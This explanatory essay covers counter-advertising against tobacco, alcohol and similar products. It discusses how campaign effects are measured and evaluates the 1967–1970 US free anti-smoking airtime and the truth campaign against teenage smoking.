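# Grassroots counter-advertising and public views of technology harms

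## What counter-advertising is and how its effects are measured

An anti-smoking billboard in California showed one cowboy telling another, "I miss my lung, Bob." Both men were on horseback and looked like the Marlboro man from the cigarette advertisements.

The billboard is an example of counter-advertising: publicity meant to turn people against a product, a practice or the companies behind it. Health departments, charities, activists and bereaved families have used it against cigarettes, drunk driving and illegal drugs, and more recently against social media and AI chatbots. The effects of these campaigns are hard to establish. A campaign can change what people believe without changing what they do, and an anti-smoking campaign can help to change a law without persuading any smokers.

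### Kinds of campaign, and who pays

Researchers define counter-advertising differently. *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media* (Agostinelli and Grube, 2002) includes any factual or persuasive media message that offsets alcohol advertising, even warning labels on bottles and brewers' own commercials for responsible drinking. The narrower definition excludes the brewers' commercials, and young viewers also seem to see these as different. When researchers showed people aged 16 to 22 commercials such as Anheuser-Busch's "Know when to say when", the viewers ranked preventing drunk driving third among the company's motives, behind improving its image and selling its beer.

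Counter-marketing is a sustained programme of counter-advertising with its own brand, audience research and budget. California's health department began one in 1990 with a 14-month, $28.6 million campaign funded by a state tobacco tax (Palmedo, Dorfman and colleagues, 2017, *Countermarketing Alcohol and Unhealthy Food*). The national truth campaign against teenage smoking followed in 2000, with money from the tobacco companies' legal settlement. Palmedo and colleagues include attacks on companies in their definition of counter-marketing. But a programme can have a brand and a large budget while its messages are only about diseased lungs, so it is clearer to treat message content separately.

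An industry-focused message attacks the companies' conduct, not the user's choice. Tobacco researchers call this industry denormalisation. The term "denormalisation" alone also covers efforts to make smoking itself look abnormal. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a study of Norwegian data, cites evidence that these efforts have helped to stigmatise people who still smoke, including those who tried to quit and failed.

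Subvertising means altering or imitating a company's advertisements to criticise it, usually without permission. A recent example is a parody poster in London about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. California's anti-smoking advertisements similarly borrowed Marlboro's cowboy imagery, but they were publicly funded.

Volunteers have sometimes achieved a lot without that money. In 1974 a British citizens' group published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet on how Nestlé marketed powdered milk as a substitute for breastfeeding, and a worldwide boycott of the company followed in 1977. In the 1990s a community coalition in Philadelphia stopped the tobacco company RJ Reynolds from test-marketing a new menthol cigarette to African Americans. Many other campaigns combine volunteer work with outside support. A group of unpaid parents may depend on a government grant, or on public service announcements, which broadcasters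 carry for free. The source of the money also affects what records are available later. A health department that buys airtime has invoices showing how much it bought and where, but there are no such records for a pamphlet passed from hand to hand.

### Two routes to a change in behaviour

On the direct route, a person sees the message, changes a belief, forms an intention and acts on it. The psychological theories behind most health campaigns focus mainly on what a person expects to gain or lose by smoking, drinking or driving drunk. A commercial that describes the damage from cigarettes and ends with a quit line number relies on this route.

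The policy route can change behaviour without changing what the drinker or smoker believes. Advertising or news coverage makes an issue more prominent, officials respond with a law, and the law changes behaviour by threatening punishment or by making the product harder to get or use. In *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010) describe a campaign about second-hand smoke that might leave smokers unmoved but raise public support for banning smoking in certain places, and the ban might then lead some of those smokers to quit. In *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, Yanovitzky (2000) imagines a casual smoker who has seen the commercials and accepts the risks but enjoys smoking, and who quits only when smoking in public places becomes illegal and non-smokers start to react angrily.

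Those angry non-smokers are an example of a further influence, social norms, and both works treat them that way. A smoker who never saw an advertisement can stop because friends talked about the campaign and some of them stopped. This happens alongside persuasion and legislation, and researchers have trouble separating its effects from theirs.

Children's aspirin in the United States is an example of both routes working on one product. Researchers had associated the drug with Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. Wakefield and colleagues report that use of the drug and cases of the disease fell abruptly during news coverage of the debate over its risks. After warnings appeared on the bottles, cases fell again, by a smaller amount, until the disease had almost disappeared. Parents had little reason to resist, though, because substitutes were available and, as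 Yanovitzky points out, their interests matched those of the health agencies. Persuasion alone tends not to be enough for smokers and drinkers, who get something from the habit that they would rather keep.

The evidence that Wakefield and colleagues reviewed fits this fairly well. They judged it strong for tobacco campaigns, many of which ran alongside tax rises and smoke-free laws, and for seat belt and drink-driving campaigns accompanied by police enforcement. They judged it weak for campaigns to reduce drinking in general. In North Carolina, seat belt use rose from 63% to 80% with the Click It or Ticket programme. The slogan itself announced enforcement, so it makes little sense to separate the effect of the advertising from that of the law.

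People also drop out at every step of the direct route. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of earlier reviews, found that evidence became scarcer and less consistent as the outcome moved from awareness towards actual exercise. Some campaigns produce a boomerang effect, a change in the opposite direction to the one intended. Agostinelli and Grube describe how this could happen when heavy drinkers pay close attention to a warning, argue against it in their minds, and become more convinced that their drinking is fine.

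The policy route can stall too, most obviously between policy attention (bills introduced and hearings held) and policy action (laws passed, money spent and rules enforced). Legislators can give an issue a good deal of attention, while giving up little themselves, without ever acting on it.

### Agreement without urgency

Agostinelli and Grube cite a national survey in which 67% of American adults supported a ban on liquor advertisements on television and 61% supported a ban on beer and wine advertisements. Congress has passed neither ban. The industry's influence and the courts' protection of commercial speech probably explain part of this, but the percentages also don't measure how much those adults cared.

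Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. An issue can have broad agreement but low salience because people can agree with a measure without making it a priority. A person can sincerely favour an advertising ban, along with twenty other measures, and never think of it when voting. Pollsters therefore measure salience separately from support, often by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, which makes them choose one issue over the others.

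Politicians have reason to treat the two differently. A legislator risks little by ignoring a large majority on an issue that decides nobody's vote, but may lose a seat by ignoring a smaller group prepared to switch parties. *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, a study of American legislators and the public on social media, predicts that members of Congress will react more to their supporters' shifts of attention on an issue that fills 10% of those supporters' discussion than on one that fills 1%. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* cites a 2012 finding by Lax and Phillips that policy matches public opinion more closely on salient issues. Their comparison covered a single point in time, so it leaves open whether policy moves towards opinion when an issue becomes salient, which is what a campaigner would most like to know. Salience also doesn't show which policy the public wants. If the public is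 preoccupied with an issue but evenly split on it, officials have a reason to act, but any choice is politically risky.

*How Can We Size Your Core Issue?* notes that definitions of salience overlap and vary between studies. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, for instance, defines a salient issue as one that gets a lot of media attention and is therefore a high priority for the public. This definition assumes that coverage produces concern, so a study that uses it cannot test whether it does.

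People can also become concerned about something narrower than a campaigner hopes. A person shocked by a death linked to a chatbot may want chatbot rules, which are laws on how chatbots treat users, such as disclosure, age limits and duties when a user mentions suicide. The same person may have no view on frontier AI rules, which are laws on the development of the most capable models, such as risk assessments, outside testing and incident reports.

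### Getting an issue into the news

Agenda-setting is when news coverage changes which issues the public and politicians think about. If journalists and office-holders focus intensely on border security, for example, more voters come to see it as a pressing concern. Good Authority, a political science publication, gives this example but notes that the media also respond to what audiences want, so coverage may follow concern as well as lead it. If the two rise together on a graph, we can't tell from the graph which came first.

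Earned media is news coverage and sharing that a campaign gets without paying for it. In Costa Rica, tobacco control advocates called a press conference to denounce the health minister's private meeting with industry representatives, and any coverage that followed was earned media. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* found that exposing industry conduct was the most common tactic, appearing in 73% of the papers it reviewed. A volunteer group may get most of its exposure from earned media.

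Coverage can use an episodic frame, which describes one case or victim, or a thematic frame, which describes the general pattern and its causes. A report on a cyclist killed by a drunk driver is episodic, while a report on how supermarket discounts affect the nation's drinking is thematic. The choice of frame may affect which remedy seems natural. *Representations of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in UK newspapers* examined coverage of a proposed price floor for alcohol and suggested that frequent stories about cheap drink and supermarket promotions suited a structural remedy. Stories about badly behaved young people suited it less because they made the problem look like individual misconduct. The paper inferred this from the articles and did not test how readers interpreted them.

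Yanovitzky notes that journalists favour stories with conflict, drama and a personal angle. A single victim's story has a good chance of getting an issue into the news, but campaigners who want a law also need someone to argue that the case is part of a pattern and that a law would address it.

### Counting exposure

Advertisers measure volume in gross rating points, which are the percentage of an audience reached multiplied by the average number of exposures per person reached. If a commercial reaches 50% of the teenagers in a city an average of four times each, the campaign has delivered 50 × 4 = 200 points. Very different campaigns can have the same score, since a commercial that reaches every teenager twice also scores 200, as does one that reaches a tenth of them twenty times. Gross rating points also count opportunities to see an advertisement, whether or not anyone paid attention.

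Saffer explains in *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* that additional counter-advertising reduces consumption by less when its level is already high, so going from 200 points to 400 should have a smaller effect than the first 200 did.

### Study designs and how they go wrong

A dose-response study tests whether places or people with more exposure to a campaign changed more. Its usual weakness is prior trends. If smoking was already falling faster in the cities that got the most advertising, the faster decline will look like an effect of the campaign. Measuring exposure by asking people which advertisements they remember introduces another error. Teenagers who already dislike tobacco companies are more likely to notice and recall commercials attacking those companies, and less likely to smoke, so recall and not smoking will be correlated even if the commercials had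 no effect. Measuring exposure with gross rating points for each local television market avoids this selective recall, but not the problem of prior trends. Because of the tapering that Saffer describes, a study that compares heavy exposure with very heavy exposure could also miss a real effect.

Time-series studies follow the same population over months or years and check whether behaviour changes after advertising or coverage does. Yanovitzky and Bennett (1999) used this design in *Media Attention, Institutional Response, and Health Behavior Change* to study American news coverage of drunk driving. It suits the policy route, since laws take years to pass and take effect, but other things also change in those years. Alcohol-related traffic deaths in the United States fell sharply between 1982 and 1996, but Agostinelli and Grube caution against crediting any one initiative, because the campaigns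 of the period coincided with sobriety checkpoints, a higher drinking age and changes to speeding laws. A long series can also show when effects fade. Wakefield and colleagues found that the benefits of anti-tobacco campaigns declined after the campaigns stopped, which a single survey in the last week of advertising would have missed.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to see a message and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, earlier attitudes cannot explain a systematic difference in the answers. *Can counter-advertising exposing alcohol sponsorship and harms influence sport spectators' support* reports an Australian experiment of this kind and concludes that even brief exposure to counter-advertisements could increase support for regulating alcohol sponsorship in elite sport. This is decent evidence that the messages can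 change opinion, but much weaker evidence that the change lasts or affects behaviour outside the study. Participants watch because a researcher has asked them to, they usually answer soon afterwards, and many people who state an intention never act on it. Support can also rise without a rise in salience, which researchers would have to ask about separately.

Field experiments come closer to ordinary life. Researchers deliver a campaign in some towns and not in others, ideally choosing the towns at random, and compare what residents do. This is the strongest of the designs for isolating cause and effect, but Yanovitzky notes that controlled trials such as the Minnesota Heart Health Program found small or no effects on behaviour, while evaluations of uncontrolled programmes, such as California's anti-smoking campaign, found considerable effects. The uncontrolled evaluations may have mistaken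 existing trends for effects. The trials may also have been too weak a test, since people in the comparison towns were watching the same national news and the trial messages added little to what everyone was already hearing.

Both explanations are probably partly right. But the field experiment has a more basic limitation for campaigns that aim at legislation. If a campaign won a state law, the law would apply equally in the campaign town and the comparison town, so the experiment would show no effect from it.

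## Free airtime for anti-smoking messages in the United States, 1967–1970

Between July 1967 and the end of 1970, American television and radio stations broadcast anti-smoking messages for free. Federal regulators required this of every station that carried cigarette commercials after a complaint from one lawyer, John Banzhaf.

### Banzhaf's complaint

On 1 December 1966 Banzhaf wrote to WCBS-TV in New York and asked for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He relied on the fairness doctrine, a rule of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. The U.S. Supreme Court later summarised the doctrine as requiring stations to present discussion of public issues and give each side fair coverage. The FCC had applied the principle to advertising for a consumer product only once before, in a 1946 case about alcohol. The cigarette commercials didn't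 mention health, but Banzhaf argued that they took a side by showing youthful, sophisticated people enjoying cigarettes, which presented smoking as desirable.

According to *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that settled the dispute, the station replied that it had already covered the health question in its news programmes. It had also run five free American Cancer Society announcements in recent months. Banzhaf sent the correspondence to the FCC in January 1967, and on 2 June the FCC agreed with him. It told stations to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking and suggested several public service announcements each week, but left the content and scheduling to the stations. It said its decision applied only to cigarettes.

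Eight cigarette manufacturers, their trade association (the Tobacco Institute) and broadcasters sued to overturn the FCC's ruling, while Banzhaf sued for equal time. The judges rejected all the challenges in November 1968. The industry had cited a 1965 law that required health warnings on cigarette packs but barred regulators from requiring them in advertisements. The judges answered that the FCC had placed a duty on the stations and required nothing in the advertisements themselves. On free speech, they reasoned that the ruling banned nothing, and that a debate in which only one side can afford regular airtime is a poor test of either side's case. They doubted that someone who hears "a hundred 'yeses' for each 'no'" is adequately informed.

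Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, report that the three national networks ran a combined 1,300 messages in 1968, or three to four a day, and 1,560 in 1970. They put the market value of the 1970 messages at $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. Broadcasters bore the cost of the airtime. The campaign was grassroots only in its origin, because Banzhaf won the airtime but the American Cancer Society, the heart and lung associations and the US Public Health Service produced the messages.

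### Cigarette consumption before and after the ban

Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television after 1 January 1971. Stations had been required to broadcast replies only if they ran the commercials, and the number of anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level.

J. Skelly Wright, who dissented when a federal court upheld the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), thought consumption figures clearly showed that smoking had increased because the anti-smoking messages had disappeared. Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 545.7 billion in 1968 and 528.9 billion in 1969. The total rose to 536.4 billion in 1970 and was projected to reach 546.0 billion in 1971. But Wright had the date of the ban wrong by a year. The messages were still on the air throughout 1970, when consumption started to rise again.

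Consumption per person gives a more favourable picture. It fell in every year of the messages, including 1970, when the population grew faster than cigarette sales. Warner (2004) describes this as the first four-year decline since the cigarette was introduced. In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), Doron contrasts a fall of 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970 with sales growth of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. But the first figure is per person and the second is for total sales, which grow with the population. Total consumption went from falling about 0.8% a year to rising 2.5% a year, which is still a reversal but a smaller one than Doron's figures suggest.

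Smokers' responses also varied with education and income. Warner writes that smoking among the least educated Americans hardly changed while graduates quit, which opened a gap of nearly 10 percentage points by the mid-1970s. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a review of control measures, reports that poorer groups responded much more to the television messages than they had to the health scares of the 1950s, which had spread mainly through print. Television may have reached people whom newspapers had missed, but had too little effect to close the gap.

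### Estimates of the messages' effect

The messages aired nationally, so researchers had no region without them to use for comparison. Most used time series instead. They built equations to predict cigarette consumption per person from prices and other influences, then checked whether consumption was lower than predicted while the messages aired.

Hamilton (1972) estimated that cigarette advertising raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per person a year and that the anti-smoking messages lowered it by 531. If both figures are right, taking both off the air would have raised consumption by 436 cigarettes per person a year, about 22 packs. Warner (1977) fitted an equation to the years before the anti-smoking campaign and projected it forward. He found that single events, such as a major health report, briefly cut consumption by 4% to 5%, but that the effect of continuous publicity and policy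 accumulated. He concluded that without this publicity and policy, consumption in 1975 would have been 20% to 30% higher. That estimate covers all anti-smoking publicity and policy since 1964, so only part of the effect is due to the free messages.

*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviewed these and later studies. Most found that the messages had reduced smoking, with estimates ranging from a small effect to a 14% drop in consumption per person. Ippolito, Murphy and Sant (1979) found no separate effect and attributed the decline in smoking to a delayed response to the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, published in January 1964.

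The studies could disagree this much partly because several of them represented the messages with a yes-or-no variable, set to "yes" for 1967 to 1970 and "no" otherwise. Such a variable also captures the effects of anything else that was different about those years. Gallet and Agarwal (1999) raise a related objection to the yes-or-no variables economists have used for the health news of the 1960s.

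Lewit and colleagues had better data for this purpose, though only on teenagers. They used a national health survey of young people aged 12 to 17, who were questioned between March 1966 and March 1970 without their parents in the room. Of the 5,308 in the analysis, about a third answered before July 1967, and 14.6% of them smoked, compared with 12.4% of those who answered later. After adjustment for cigarette prices, family income, age and other characteristics, the difference was 3.0 percentage points. The messages seem to have affected whether teenagers smoked, but to have had little or no effect on how many cigarettes they smoked.

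The survey also recorded how much television each teenager watched. Before July 1967, each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking. Afterwards the figure was 0.3 points. This is probably the strongest evidence that the messages themselves had an effect, since there is no obvious reason why a tax rise or a newspaper story would weaken the link between television and smoking.

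Other results from the same study are less convincing. When Lewit and colleagues estimated how many messages each teenager had seen, the simplest version of the analysis showed no statistically significant effect. The effect was also largest in the first year, when the messages were fewest. Compared with the period before the messages, teenage smoking was 5.2 points lower in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third, while the number of messages rose throughout. Lewit and colleagues explain this as an initial shock that wore off while an underlying rise in teenage smoking continued. This is plausible and fits Saffer's point about diminishing returns, but a separate event in 1967 would have produced much the same pattern.

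They also acknowledge that the survey covered too short a period to estimate an underlying trend. If teenage smoking was already rising, as they assume, their estimate is too low. Another survey gives some support for this, finding that the share of people aged 12 to 18 who smoked rose from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970. Supporters of the advertising ban cited that increase as proof that the messages had failed with teenagers. But this second survey began after the messages did, so it can't show how many teenagers would have smoked without them.

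### Health reports, warning labels and taxes

The 1964 report is the obvious alternative explanation, and Doron credits it with an immediate fall of about 4% in total consumption. But on the usual measure, consumption per person rose in 1965 and 1966, which makes it less likely that the report was still reducing consumption in 1968. William Kloepfer of the Tobacco Institute cited this rise to argue that the decline had been irregular, in a reply to Doron published in *Saccharin and Cigarettes*, the letters page of the magazine *Regulation*. Warning labels appeared on packs in 1966, but Doron found that they had no significant effect.

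Taxes are a more serious problem. Kloepfer suggested that state tax rises had depressed sales in 1968 and 1969, but admitted that this was unproven. In Lewit and colleagues' sample, the average inflation-adjusted price of a pack was about 7.5% higher during the messages than before. Their best estimate is that a 10% price rise cuts adult consumption by about 4% (a price elasticity of −0.4), so a 7.5% rise would cut it by about 3%. Consumption per person actually fell by between 7% and 8%, based on Doron's figure of 2.6% a year for three years. The price change is only approximate because the survey visited different places at different times, but it looks large enough to explain a good part of the decline, but not all of it.

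After the ban, cigarette prices rose faster than inflation for another two years, but total sales still increased, which also counts against a purely tax-based explanation. The free messages probably reduced smoking, but by how much is much less certain, because every estimate depends on what else was happening in the same three and a half years.

### Why the companies accepted the ban

Wright called the ban "a dramatic legislative coup for the tobacco industry". He argued that the free messages had trapped the companies. Cigarette commercials mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, so a company that stopped advertising on its own would lose customers to its rivals. But the commercials also obliged stations to run the anti-smoking messages, which were shrinking the market for every company. The companies would all be better off if they stopped together, but agreeing among themselves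 to do so might have broken antitrust law.

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, offered the Senate to take the industry's commercials off the air by September 1970 at the latest if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. The industry rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase the commercials out over four years. Doron found that investors had already recognized that a ban could raise profits. A 1968 report by the stockbrokers Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at RJ Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies. The eventual law also delayed federal action to require warnings in cigarette advertisements and stopped the states from imposing stricter advertising rules.

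However, the companies could not have expected to keep their commercials on the old terms. Earlier in 1969, the Federal Communications Commission had proposed a ban on broadcast cigarette commercials. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, was preparing to require health warnings in cigarette advertisements, and the law that had prevented this expired that summer, just before Cullman made the offer. If the companies expected to lose their commercials anyway, they had good reason to volunteer to withdraw them and ask for something in return.

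The financial evidence is mixed. Doron reports that the companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970. The Surgeon General's chapter found that by the mid-1970s they were spending more than before the ban, even after adjusting for inflation. Wooster and Gallet (2005) studied the share prices of five cigarette makers around 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that anti-smoking policies had cost the industry about $1.5 billion. This makes it unlikely that regulation as a whole benefited the companies, but they could still have preferred the ban to more years of free anti-smoking messages. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, studied share prices around the ban itself and got results that conflicted with those of an earlier study.

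The companies evidently preferred a quick and complete withdrawal to the situation they were in by 1969. The free messages were one reason and the threat of harsher rules was another, and the timing of Cullman's offer fits both. If the messages helped bring about the ban, they did so by making the existing arrangement expensive for the companies, rather than through the public pressure that campaigners usually hope for.

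Studies disagree about whether the ban on cigarette commercials increased or reduced smoking. Hamilton and Doron concluded that it had increased smoking. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, by Tremblay and Tremblay, argues that a ban reduces smoking because it weakens competition between cigarette makers, which raises prices. Lewit and colleagues judged the ban no better or worse for teenagers than the free anti-smoking messages. None of the studies in the Surgeon General's chapter could measure the effect on generations who grew up without cigarette commercials on television, which may matter most in the long run.

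### Whether such a right exists now

Banzhaf had neither the money nor an organisation large enough to buy network time, but because of a legal duty on broadcasters, his one complaint gave anti-smoking messages national exposure for more than three years. Other campaigners could use the precedent for a while, and in 1971 Friends of the Earth won a similar ruling about car advertisements. But by then the FCC had declared that smoking and health was no longer a controversial issue, and a federal appeals court also upheld that decision.

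The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987, as the Cato Institute notes, and Americans now have no comparable right to answer a product's advertising. A separate equal-time law covers candidates for public office. Tobacco companies had to run corrective statements on television and in newspapers in 2017 and 2018, but *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* traces these to a lawsuit the Justice Department filed in 1999. A private citizen who objects to a company's commercials today has to buy airtime to answer them or persuade a broadcaster to donate it.

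## The truth campaign against teenage smoking

Legal settlements with tobacco companies paid for the truth campaign, so it did not need donated airtime. Florida had sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in a 1997 settlement they agreed to fund a two-year, $200 million programme against teenage smoking. The state's health department launched the advertising in 1998 under the name "truth". In November of that year, the companies settled with 46 other states for $206 billion over 25 years. This second settlement set up a charity, the American Legacy Foundation, which began a national truth campaign in February 2000.

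Florida brought teenagers together at a summit in 1998 and supported their organisation, Students Working Against Tobacco, but professionals made the campaign's commercials. Jeffrey Hicks, the president of the Miami advertising agency Crispin, Porter & Bogusky, explained the reasoning behind the campaign in *The strategy behind Florida's "truth" campaign*. The National Cancer Institute (2020) is therefore only partly right to describe the campaign as designed by young people for their peers. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programmes, advertising and public relations firms developed the marketing while grassroots advocacy drove it. The national foundation gave a student a seat on its board, alongside governors, attorneys general and doctors.

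### Why the advertisements attacked the companies

Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) explain the campaign's reasoning in *Getting to the Truth*, a report for the foundation. Its designers assumed that teenagers take up smoking to express independence, risk-taking and rebellion, so telling them not to smoke could easily make it more attractive. The commercials therefore presented facts about smoking and the companies' marketing without telling viewers what to do. They often used the industry's own statements, and they showed teenagers confronting the companies. A teenager who wanted to rebel could do so by refusing to buy cigarettes. The foundation also marketed truth as a brand, like Nike or Sprite, with T-shirts and stickers.

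In the best-known commercial, "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside the headquarters of a major tobacco company to show how many people tobacco killed each day. The foundation's research found it the most effective of the early advertisements. Its message is about both the industry and death from smoking, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more to viewers.

In autumn 2000, interviewers telephoned a national sample of young people, described the opening of a commercial and asked what happened next. About 75% of those aged 12 to 17 could describe at least one truth advertisement correctly, and they judged nearly 90% of the ones they had seen to be convincing. These figures are high for a campaign that had been on air for ten months, but they measure awareness and approval rather than smoking.

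### The fall in smoking, 1999–2002

Unlike the free messages of 1967 to 1970, the truth commercials reached some television markets much more often than others. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) used these differences in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*.

The researchers took their smoking data from the 1997 to 2002 rounds of Monitoring the Future, a survey that questions about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 every spring. They counted anyone who had smoked in the past 30 days as a smoker. To measure exposure to the truth campaign, they added up the gross rating points it had delivered in each of the country's 210 television markets between its launch and the survey. Students questioned before 2000 had an exposure of zero. They then estimated how a student's odds of smoking varied with exposure in the market where the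 student went to school. They adjusted for the student's grade, sex, race and parents' education, the market's income, education and population, and the state's cigarette prices and spending on tobacco control.

Smoking fell from 25.3% of students in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Students with more exposure to the truth campaign were less likely to smoke (odds ratio 0.78, where 1 means no difference). The campaign showed little effect in spring 2000, when it was a few months old, but a statistically significant one by 2001.

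Farrelly and colleagues credited the campaign with about 22% of the decline. This is a share of the fall in smoking, so it doesn't mean that the campaign cut smoking by 22%. Smoking fell by 7.3 percentage points, and by their estimate it would have fallen by 5.7 points without the campaign, to 19.6%. The campaign's contribution is the difference between the two:

7.3 − 5.7 = 1.6 percentage points

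1.6 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 22% of the decline

Without the campaign, about 16 more students in every 1,000 would have been smoking in 2002. CrimeSolutions gives the difference as 1.5 percentage points, probably because of rounding, and translates it into roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. That is a large number for one advertising campaign, though more than three-quarters of the decline in smoking would have happened without it.

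Teenage smoking had been falling since the mid-1990s, and cigarette prices jumped after the 1998 settlement as the tobacco companies passed on its cost. The annual decline in smoking grew from 3.2% before the campaign to 6.8% after it began, but higher prices could account for some of that increase. The study adjusts for prices in each state, and a nationwide price rise can't explain why smoking was lower in the markets that got more advertising. However, exposure was zero everywhere before 2000 and built up over the next two years. The study is therefore partly comparing earlier students with later ones, and in that part of the comparison a national trend could look like an effect of the campaign.

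Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) raise a different problem in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*. Rural areas generally have more smokers, and if they also get fewer of the commercials, smoking will be lower where exposure is higher even if the commercials do nothing. The 2005 study's adjustments for income, education and population should remove some of this bias, but probably not all. The estimated effect tapered off at high exposure, as expected from Saffer's point about diminishing returns.

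### First cigarettes, 1997–2004

A second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), followed a national sample of 8,904 young people, aged 12 to 17 in 1997, through yearly interviews until 2004. For each year, it estimated how likely someone who had never smoked was to try a cigarette, depending on how much truth advertising their television market had received so far. It adjusted for family circumstances, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, among other things.

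An extra 10,000 gross rating points, or an average of 100 exposures per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. At age 20, for example, 6.8% of those who had never smoked tried a cigarette, compared with a modeled 8.5% without the campaign. Summing such differences from 2000 to 2004 gave an estimate that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from trying smoking.

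Supporters often quote this as the number of smokers prevented. NSMC, a British social marketing organisation, writes that truth "kept 450,000 young people from smoking". But the interviewers had asked about first cigarettes, and many people who try one never smoke regularly. The people in the sample were also between 15 and 20 when the campaign started, so many were already older than its target audience of 12 to 17. The study used interviews only up to 2004, so it can't distinguish people who never smoked from people who started a few years later than they otherwise would have.

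Some evidence suggests that the effect wears off. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) followed 12th graders from Monitoring the Future for one or two years after they left school. Among the 7,502 who had never smoked, those who had lived in markets with more anti-smoking advertising at 18 were no less likely to have started. Yet in the same programme's surveys of school students from 2000 to 2015, more advertising was associated with less smoking at the time of the survey. Colston and colleagues suggest that the advertisements work in the short term but that the effect may not last after students leave school. Other explanations are possible. Only 4.5% of the group had started smoking, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. The exposure measure also combined truth with the states' own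 campaigns and left out everything that young people saw online.

Most of the early evaluators had ties to the campaign. Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president, and Lyndon Haviland, who had been its chief operating officer, co-wrote the 2005 study. RTI International, the research institute where Farrelly worked, coordinated the foundation's evaluations. By one count, the foundation funded 12 studies of the national campaign, while two had other funding and three did not disclose theirs. The foundation's involvement matters less for the two Farrelly studies, because both used large surveys that would have taken place without the campaign. But the evaluators still chose the statistical models, and the 22% and 450,000 estimates depend on those choices.

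### The foundation's experiment and "Think. Don't Smoke"

The foundation also supported an experiment that is less well known than the other studies. Davis and colleagues describe how researchers chose seven communities in five states, most of which had seen relatively little truth advertising. They randomly assigned matched communities to receive more of it or not, and raised the volume in two of them to between 100% and 120% of the national average. The extra advertising produced only modest differences in students' awareness of the campaign and no significant differences in tobacco-related outcomes. Seven communities are too few to rule out an effect of the size that the 2005 study found. Still, this was the only test of the national campaign that assigned exposure at random, and its results don't show that the campaign worked.

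The researchers also used the same data to compare students by how often they remembered seeing truth commercials. They had surveyed 34,740 students in 2000, and 47% of them completed all three annual rounds. Among students who were not smoking at the start, those who often recalled the commercials had 25% lower odds of having become smokers by the end than those who rarely or never recalled them. This comparison is open to the selective recall problem. The study adjusted for many earlier characteristics, including whether students already knew the campaign's slogan, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

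The same students also answered questions about "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that the tobacco company Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002 with a budget of more than $100 million a year. Its commercials generally featured young role models explaining why they had decided not to smoke, and they left out addiction and long-term illness. Davis and colleagues report that students who often recalled the commercials had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon. But the commercials were not associated with four other measures of intention or with starting to smoke, and among students at low risk of smoking they were associated with slightly stronger anti-smoking attitudes. The campaign seems more likely to have had no useful effect on behaviour than to have made many teenagers smoke.

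Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in a journal article also titled *Getting to the truth*, had already found Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign counterproductive in another respect. They compared national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds from before the truth campaign's launch and ten months after it. Exposure to truth was associated with stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while exposure to "Think. Don't Smoke" was associated with more favourable views of the tobacco industry. That result may have suited Philip Morris. According to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents*, industry documents show that such campaigns served mainly as public relations. The companies tracked press coverage and their own image but never measured whether fewer young people smoked.

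The foundation's own research found a similar pattern in who the advertisements reached. Interviewers asked young people whether each commercial was convincing, grabbed their attention, gave them good reasons not to smoke and got them talking to friends. Farrelly and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. Current smokers scored truth 28% higher than the Philip Morris commercials, while young people who had firmly decided against smoking rated the two campaigns almost equally.

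### Industry-focused messages in other studies

A review of research on industry-focused messages covered 56 studies published up to 2010. Of these, 46 were American, and the two truth campaigns were the most common subject. The reviewers concluded that such messages reduce smoking among young people and that more exposure generally has more effect. But about two-thirds of the studies were cross-sectional. They compared different people, at one time or in repeated surveys, and did not follow the same people over time.

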